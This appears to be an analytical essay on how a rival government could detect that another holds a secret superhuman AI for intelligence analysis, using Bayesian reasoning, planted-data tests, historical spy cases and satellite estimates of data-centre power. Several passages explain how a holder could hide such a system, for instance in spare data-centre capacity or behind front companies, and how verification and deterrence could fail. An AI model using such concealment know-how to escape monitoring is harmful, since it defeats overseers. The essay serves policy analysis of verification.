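A rival would probably start by noticing a remarkable run of successes and asking what explained it, rather than by compiling a complete list of decisions. Starting from the run is misleading, because long records often contain such runs by chance. A government that gets 60 per cent of its decisions right has only a 1.7 per cent chance of getting its next eight all right, but over 60 decisions it has about a one in three chance of getting eight in a row right at some point.

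The chess grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura scored 45.5 out of 46 in online games in 2023, and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik publicly suggested that the streak was too improbable to be honest. Turk and Polson call this reasoning the prosecutor's fallacy, which mistakes the small chance of seeing the evidence if someone is innocent for the chance that he is innocent given the evidence. Chess.com, which hosted the games, produced nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's play and found no cheating. Polson co-wrote a Bayesian analysis that put the probability that Nakamura had played honestly at about 99.6 per cent.

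A rival can avoid this mistake by deciding beforehand which of the holder's future decisions to count and what will count as success. It should also allow for how often it checks the record. An agency that runs a 5 per cent test after every new decision has far more than a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm at some point. Turk and Polson deal with this by turning each game into a number that averages no more than 1 if the player is honest, and multiplying the numbers together. An honest player's running product has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100, however often the monitor checks it. None of their 400 simulated honest matches reached 100. But the method still needs a good description of honest play, which a rival does not have for diplomacy.

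### A spy or an AI?

A rival that avoids all these errors and finds a record too good to be explained by ordinary judgment still has to work out the cause. Suppose it initially gives a 40 per cent chance that the holder has a spy, 10 per cent that it has a hidden AI, and 50 per cent that it has neither. It then sees successes that are three times as likely with a spy or an AI as with neither. Under Bayes' theorem, the chance of a spy rises to 60 per cent and the chance of an AI to 15 per cent, while the chance of neither falls to 25 per cent.

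The rival is now fairly sure that the holder has a secret advantage, but still thinks a spy is four times as likely as an AI. A hundred more successes would not change that ratio if a spy and an AI were equally likely to produce them.

To tell whether the holder has an AI or a spy, the rival needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other. An AI might work out something that nobody knows, which a spy could not report. In the mobilisation example, suppose each division's supply officer knows about his own fuel shortage, but nobody has added the shortages together. If the holder correctly acts as though the whole force cannot move before Thursday, no single spy could have told it so. If such a judgment is eight times as likely with an AI as with a spy, odds of four to one in favour of a spy become two to one in favour of an AI. But if the holder knows a date that the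 president told two generals in a closed room, the rival should look for a spy or a microphone.

An excellent team of human analysts with several sources could have reached the same conclusion about the fuel, so this evidence counts more strongly against a single spy than in favour of AI. The rival also has to infer the holder's knowledge from its actions, and a government might wait until Friday for many reasons.

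American investigators faced a similar problem when the CIA began losing its agents in the Soviet Union in 1985. The main cause was Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who gave the KGB, the Soviet security service, the names of more than ten important sources that June. The FBI did not arrest him until February 1994. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes the many other explanations investigators had to consider.

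The best early suspect was Edward Lee Howard, a dismissed CIA trainee who had also sold secrets to the KGB. By mid-1988 the CIA had counted 16 lost agents. Howard had certainly known about three of them and might have known about seven more, but he could not have known about the other six, so at least those losses had another cause. A rival could likewise list what the holder seems to have known and check which of its possible sources could have supplied each item.

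The method did not lead quickly to Ames. In 1986 a senior official reviewed the losses and attributed each one to problems specific to that case, much as the German inquiries had explained away each clue about Ultra separately. The CIA team that looked for common features in the lost cases did not fully compare them with the surviving ones, so it missed a chance to learn how the two groups differed.

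The KGB also planted a false claim that poor technique by agents or their CIA handlers had exposed five of the cases Ames had betrayed, and CIA officers spent much of the next two years analysing it. A holder of superhuman AI could likewise leave signs of an imaginary spy, making the evidence a rival would use to tell a spy from an AI less reliable.

Investigators can also wrongly assume that an opponent would use its advantage carefully. CIA specialists believed that if the KGB had a source inside the agency, it would not arrest everyone he named at once. The KGB did roughly that with the people Ames named. His handlers told him they regretted endangering him, but that their political leaders had felt they had little choice. Similarly, a rival that expected the holder of a superhuman AI to ration its successes might not treat a long run of them as evidence of the AI.

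### Planting a clue

The rival could plant false data and see whether the holder reacts, instead of waiting for evidence. The best-known success of this kind came before the Battle of Midway in June 1942. American codebreakers had learned that the Japanese navy was about to attack a place it called "AF". Those in Hawaii thought AF was Midway Island, but others suggested Samoa, Hawaii or the west coast of the United States. NSA's *Water Shortage* (2021) explains that Admiral Chester Nimitz could not commit his limited forces on a hunch.

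Jasper Holmes, an analyst at Pearl Harbor, suggested having Midway falsely report by ordinary radio that its water equipment had failed. The navy sent Midway the instruction by undersea cable, which the Japanese could not intercept. On 22 May an American listening station in Melbourne issued its translation of a Japanese message that said AF had reported having only enough water for two weeks.

The written record of this story is incomplete. For *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*, Parker searched Nimitz's message files and war diary but found neither the order to Midway nor any mention of the plan. His account of how the plan began comes from Donald Showers, then a young officer at the next desk. But the Japanese message survives, and Parker concludes that it ended the argument over AF.

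The trick worked because the Americans had a specific question, knew that the Japanese listened to Midway's radio, and could read what the Japanese reported. A rival trying to detect superhuman analysis would have a vaguer question and usually no access to the holder's reports.

A useful test would have to separate the possible explanations for the success. The rival could put one false story only in encrypted messages, and a reaction to it would suggest a broken cipher. The rival could put a second story only in a file that a suspected spy could read, and a reaction to that one would suggest a spy. A third story could be divided into harmless-looking pieces across railway timetables, hospital orders and shipping records, and a reaction to it would suggest unusually good analysis.

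This test could fail in several ways. The holder's system might recognise the pieces as fakes, or might never collect one of them. The holder might believe the story but do nothing the rival could see, or it might recognise the test and pretend to believe the story meant for the spy. It might also act for an unrelated reason. The planted data could also mislead the rival's own people. The Melbourne station that translated the Japanese report in 1942 asked Hawaii to check whether Midway's message was authentic, so it apparently did not know about the trick. A false story about preparations for war would be especially dangerous, because the holder might respond by attacking.

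A rival therefore learns little from a lack of reaction. Suppose a government with superhuman AI would visibly react to the scattered story 20 per cent of the time, and any other government 2 per cent of the time. If the rival initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the government has such AI, a reaction raises that estimate to about 53 per cent, but silence lowers it only to about 8 per cent.

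In late 1985 the CIA suspected that the KGB was reading its communications with the field, and ran tests that produced no discernible reaction. The tests helped to rule out that explanation, but they did not reveal that Ames was carrying documents out of headquarters in plastic bags. In January 1986 the CIA sharply limited how many people knew about its Soviet operations, and its new agents seemed to survive. Some officials later wrongly concluded that the cause of the earlier losses, whatever it was, had gone away. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the CIA and FBI paid far less attention to the losses as time passed.

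### False alarms

Searches for a hidden advantage can harm people who had nothing to do with it. In 1988 the CIA investigated an employee who had access to some of the lost cases and was spending far more than their salary. The inquiry took a year and occupied the only investigator assigned to the losses. The money turned out to be a spouse's inheritance, but the employee still lost access to sensitive operations. Ames had falsely told colleagues that his own money came from his wife's family, and they had largely believed him.

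The CIA and FBI also spent months in 1987 investigating the theory that Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard, had let the KGB into the American embassy in Moscow. Lonetree had confessed to a relationship with the KGB, but the claim that he had let its officers in came from another guard, who withdrew it. The leak the agencies were investigating was real. But according to *The Spy Plot Thickens* in The Moscow Times, James Angleton, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, suspected a Soviet mole in the agency whom nobody ever found.

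Testing more governments makes false alarms more likely. If a rival tests 20 governments with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, and none of them has superhuman AI, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look suspicious. That government might then spend years trying to prove that it has no secret system, which is much harder than proving that it has one.

A government that wrongly believes a rival is ahead can also take risks to catch up. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, later blamed its lack of caution largely on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. The paper also cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress in AI, and recommends that a government project devote significant intelligence resources to finding out how much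 progress China has really made.

War over suspicion alone seems less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers without concrete evidence would probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. This prediction is untested, because no leader has faced the choice. A government that suspected a rival of having superhuman analysis could instead speed up its own AI programme, which would be much less risky than war and would need much weaker evidence to justify.

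## Could a rival see it in computing, data and staff?

Satellite images and public records can show a rival where a large AI site is and roughly how much computing it holds, but not how good its models are or what people use them for. Running a finished model for intelligence analysis also takes much less computing than creating it, so the work could fit in an ordinary-looking building or go unnoticed in a busy data centre. Purchases, contracts and hiring might reveal more, but an agency that adopts ordinary AI will produce similar signs.

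### Training and inference

To train a model, thousands of chips process an enormous amount of text and other data for weeks or months, and they keep exchanging results because they are all adjusting the same model. This is easiest when the chips are close together, so developers build huge campuses. Inference, which means running the finished model to produce answers, doesn't need such a campus. Ten thousand instances can work on ten thousand questions in different buildings or countries, with no connection between them.

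Training, the most conspicuous stage, also ends before the holder gains anything from it, and it produces files that staff can copy to another site. The campus looks the same whether the model will later write advertisements or assess troop movements.

Even training may become harder to see. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce limits on AI, points to two trends that would make hidden sites harder to find. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability, and new training methods work over slower connections, so developers can split the job among smaller sites.

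### What a large site reveals

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks large data centres using mostly public sources. According to its *Methodology*, the first hint of a new site often comes from a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. Researchers then look for the site in satellite images. Cooling equipment with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. In the United States, the diesel generators normally require an air-quality permit, and the application often gives their number and capacity.

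Cooling equipment is useful because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts (MW) of heat. The water flow rate in a permit document implied almost the same figure. Epoch uses the cooling capacity to work out how much power the computers can use, then estimates the number of chips from the types the owner was probably installing at the time.

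About 80 per cent of Epoch's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so when Epoch estimates 100 MW, the true figure is usually between 71 and 140 MW. Errors can be larger. Epoch first estimated that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin used 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

In September 2026, the largest site on Epoch AI's list of AI data centers was Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 946 MW. By November, a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it at 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Colossus 2 still had more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that it could do the work of 1.11 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that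 researchers use as a common unit, compared with 818,000 for New Carlisle.

The method also works in countries that publish less. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. A satellite image shows coloured streaks on some of the cooling fans at one of the site's buildings. Epoch attributes the streaks to motion, and judged the building to be operating partly on that basis. A rival doesn't need to do this work itself. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis, a private research firm, sells companies its own data-centre model based partly on satellite images.

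Chip sales provide another check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even classified government programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels. Parties to a treaty would have access to those sales records, but a rival without one might have to steal them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that data centres contain many other specialised components, whose suppliers could also reveal a hidden site.

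A large site also needs a lot of electricity, and transmission lines are visible from space. A state could avoid them by generating power on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state might be able to generate substantial power covertly.

### What outsiders miss

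Satellites are much less useful for identifying small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible differences from ordinary buildings disappear as a site shrinks. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and fits in a building of around 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. With 1,000 H100s, it can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. With 100, it fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

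The 10 MW limit rests on a single study. Its image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it, but four sites are too few to establish a limit. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also warn that a state deliberately hiding a site might conceal 10,000 H100s or more, though concealing 100,000 would be difficult.

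Some large buildings are also hard to assess from outside. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external cooling fans, yet according to Epoch each can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch estimates that its public database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

Even a complete map of data centers would leave out what a rival most needs to know, which is who uses each site, what they use it for and how good their models are. AI companies rent computing from firms such as Amazon and Oracle, and the arrangements for a particular site are often secret. A developer can use one site to train a model, answer customers' questions and run experiments at the same time. The size of a site limits how much computing a developer could have used there, but two developers with equal computing can produce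 models of very different quality.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that DeepSeek's low-cost models surprised many American officials in 2025. Tim Fist told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the initial American reaction relied entirely on DeepSeek's own analysis of what its model could do. He called for a government team to predict the abilities of unreleased models from their code, published research and indirect signals. A hidden model would be much harder to judge than DeepSeek's, which the company had released and wanted people to notice.

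### The power needed for 10,000 AI analysts

Suppose the holder runs 10,000 instances of its AI day and night. One chip can often serve several instances at once, because it can fetch part of the model from memory and use it for all of them before fetching the next part. Serving more instances per chip saves power but slows each one down. A chip can serve fewer instances if the model is larger or keeps long documents in memory.

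The table assumes that each instance writes 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, several times faster than a person can read. The number of instances per chip is also an assumption, chosen to cover models from a small, efficient one to a very large one. The power per chip comes from Epoch's figures for three real sites. A "chip" here means the equivalent of one H100 in calculating speed, which is a rough unit for inference because it ignores memory.

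| | Small, efficient model | Middle case | Very large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances per chip | 20 | 2 | 0.2 (five chips each) |
| Total output per chip, tokens a second | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Chips needed | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Power per chip, including its server | 0.85 kW (as at Colossus 2) | 1.27 kW (as at New Carlisle) | 2.1 kW (as at Horinger) |
| Total computing power | 0.4 MW | 6 MW | 105 MW |
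| Share of Colossus 2's 946 MW | 0.04% | 0.7% | 11% |

Cooling and other overheads would add roughly 20 to 50 per cent. If each instance had to write twice as fast and the output per chip stayed the same, the holder would need twice as many chips. The range is very wide, but even the highest figure is about a ninth of the figure for the largest site in September 2026.

In the first two cases the computers would draw less than 10 MW, so a satellite might miss a building that held only the analysis cell. The third case would need a large site, which a rival could probably find. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, so the rival would learn little from finding one more.

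The holder may not need a separate building. Epoch AI says that AI data centres typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average. At Colossus 2, the difference between 60 and 80 per cent is about 190 MW, more than the highest estimate in the table. Ordinary growth would also help hide the extra load. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a site the size of Colossus 2 would grow by about 2 MW a day, so the middle case equals three days' growth.

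Even a laboratory's own staff might see nothing unusual in the amount of work. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents ran at once on its most-used internal platform. That number is only a rough guide to computing use, because agents may sit idle and often wait for other software to finish. Still, a laboratory that already runs 30,000 agents for programming and research could add 10,000 more without attracting much attention. The questions put to the agents would be harder to hide than the computing, because an engineer with access to the logs could read them.

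The power requirement should also fall. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the amount of computing a chip does per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After three years at that rate, the middle case would need about 1.5 MW. A holder might use the spare power to run more instances, but only so many would be useful. At 50 tokens a second each, 10,000 instances produce 43 billion tokens a day, and other software would have to condense nearly all of that before it reached a minister.

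### Data, contracts and staff

A superhuman analysis system might change what its holder buys. In the mobilisation example, the holder might buy ten years of the mobilising state's freight records and hospital orders. If the archive ran to 40 million pages, an analyst reading 200 a day would need about 800 working years to finish it. A rival that learned of the purchase from the seller could reasonably conclude that the buyer meant to use software, but not that the software was superhuman, because ordinary language models can also search large archives. The buyer might be studying trade or sanctions, or might want the records to train a model. The holder could also buy the records through a front company.

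A request for new data would be more revealing if the data were useless without better analysis. Suppose an agency orders daily satellite pictures of forty hospital car parks. A human analyst would learn little from them, but a superhuman system might combine them with records of fuel deliveries and staff rotas to detect preparations for casualties. The agency might instead be tracking an epidemic or testing an idea that won't work. A rival would need a source inside the agency or the satellite company to learn about the order at all.

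Secure computing contracts can reveal a supplier, a budget and a starting date. Epoch estimates that an AI data centre costs about $38 billion per 1,000 MW of computing power. At that rate, the three cases in the table would cost about $16 million, $240 million and $4 billion to build. The largest would be hard to keep out of a government's accounts, though renting computing could spread the cost over many years. But agencies also buy secure computing for translation, logistics and payroll, and for ordinary AI of the kind the CIA has already announced.

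An agency with superhuman analysis might also change its hiring, recruiting fewer people to summarise reports and more to test the AI's judgments or explain them to ministers. Budget cuts or ordinary software could have the same effect. A laboratory's researchers might stop publishing or move to government jobs, but a dispute at work or a better salary could explain that. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight verification proposals, two of which included monitoring where AI researchers work. Such monitoring would be more useful for finding a secret laboratory than for learning what a well-known one was doing.

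For a private laboratory, the most relevant sign seems to be a delayed release. If its computing keeps growing while its products barely improve, it may be keeping a much better model for itself or for a government. It may also have had a failed training run, found a safety problem, or built a model too expensive to sell. A rival could notice the gap by comparing the laboratory with competitors that have similar computing, but failure and secrecy would look much the same from outside.

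All five signs together are weaker evidence than they seem, because they may share a cause. Suppose a rival starts with a 2 per cent suspicion that an agency has superhuman AI, and each sign is twice as likely if the agency has it as if it doesn't. If the signs were independent, all five would raise the estimate to about 40 per cent. But a decision to adopt ordinary AI could lead an agency to buy data, order new images, sign a computing contract and change its hiring, while its supplier delayed a product for unrelated reasons. As with the clues to an attack, five signs with a single cause would count as roughly one, and the estimate would rise only to about 4 per cent.

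### Could rivals detect and deter it?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more confident that rivals could detect a dangerous lead. They argue that states would not accept a rival's bid for AI dominance, because it could either succeed and leave them at the rival's mercy or produce an AI that nobody controlled. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, at first perhaps with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case by striking its data centres. If every state expected this, none would make the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

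Deterrence of this kind requires rivals to see the project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that satellites could easily observe a compound built to create superintelligence, and that spies could learn about the work by hacking employees' devices. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* offers some evidence for the second route. According to the report it covers, someone stole intellectual property in an attack on a leading American technology company's AI data centre.

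*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that the proposal lacks clear red lines that states could monitor. It also expresses doubt that sabotage would stop a rival's progress, which makes the threat less credible.

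Epoch's work on data centres makes it hard to believe that a state could build a 1,000 MW campus without anyone noticing. But a rival couldn't tell from the campus's size whether it was training a chatbot, or how close its developers were to superintelligence. The rival would have to learn that from people, stolen files or the model's effects.

The case for deterrence is much weaker when the holder uses its lead only for analysis. Once training is over, destroying the campus would not destroy copies of the model elsewhere, and the holder could run its analysis on a small fraction of the computing that training required. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to spare data centres that provide consumer AI services. Sparing them makes sense because attacks would hurt ordinary users and could start a wider conflict, but it would also protect an analysis cell inside one.

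It is also hard to say what red line the holder would have crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that capable states would probably threaten any AI project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival. A state might see a superintelligence project that way. It is less likely to risk war over another government's improved ability to assess troop movements or judge what its neighbours will accept, even though these skills could help that government win a series of disputes.

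Keeping an AI's abilities hidden doesn't make its holder safe, because a government that can't see how good another's AI is may assume the worst. The Washington Times reports that at an event in 2025, Michael Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, said of the Chinese, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain." If other officials think this way, a laboratory could face sabotage even if it has hidden every sign of a secret model, or has no such model at all.

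Espionage is the rival's best way to reduce this uncertainty. An employee with access to the holder's internal tests could show how well its AI had analysed past crises with known outcomes, and could perhaps say which ministers were using it. The rival would still have to decide whether the source was honest and the tests were sound, but it would have evidence about the quality of the analysis, which it could not get by counting fans or chips.
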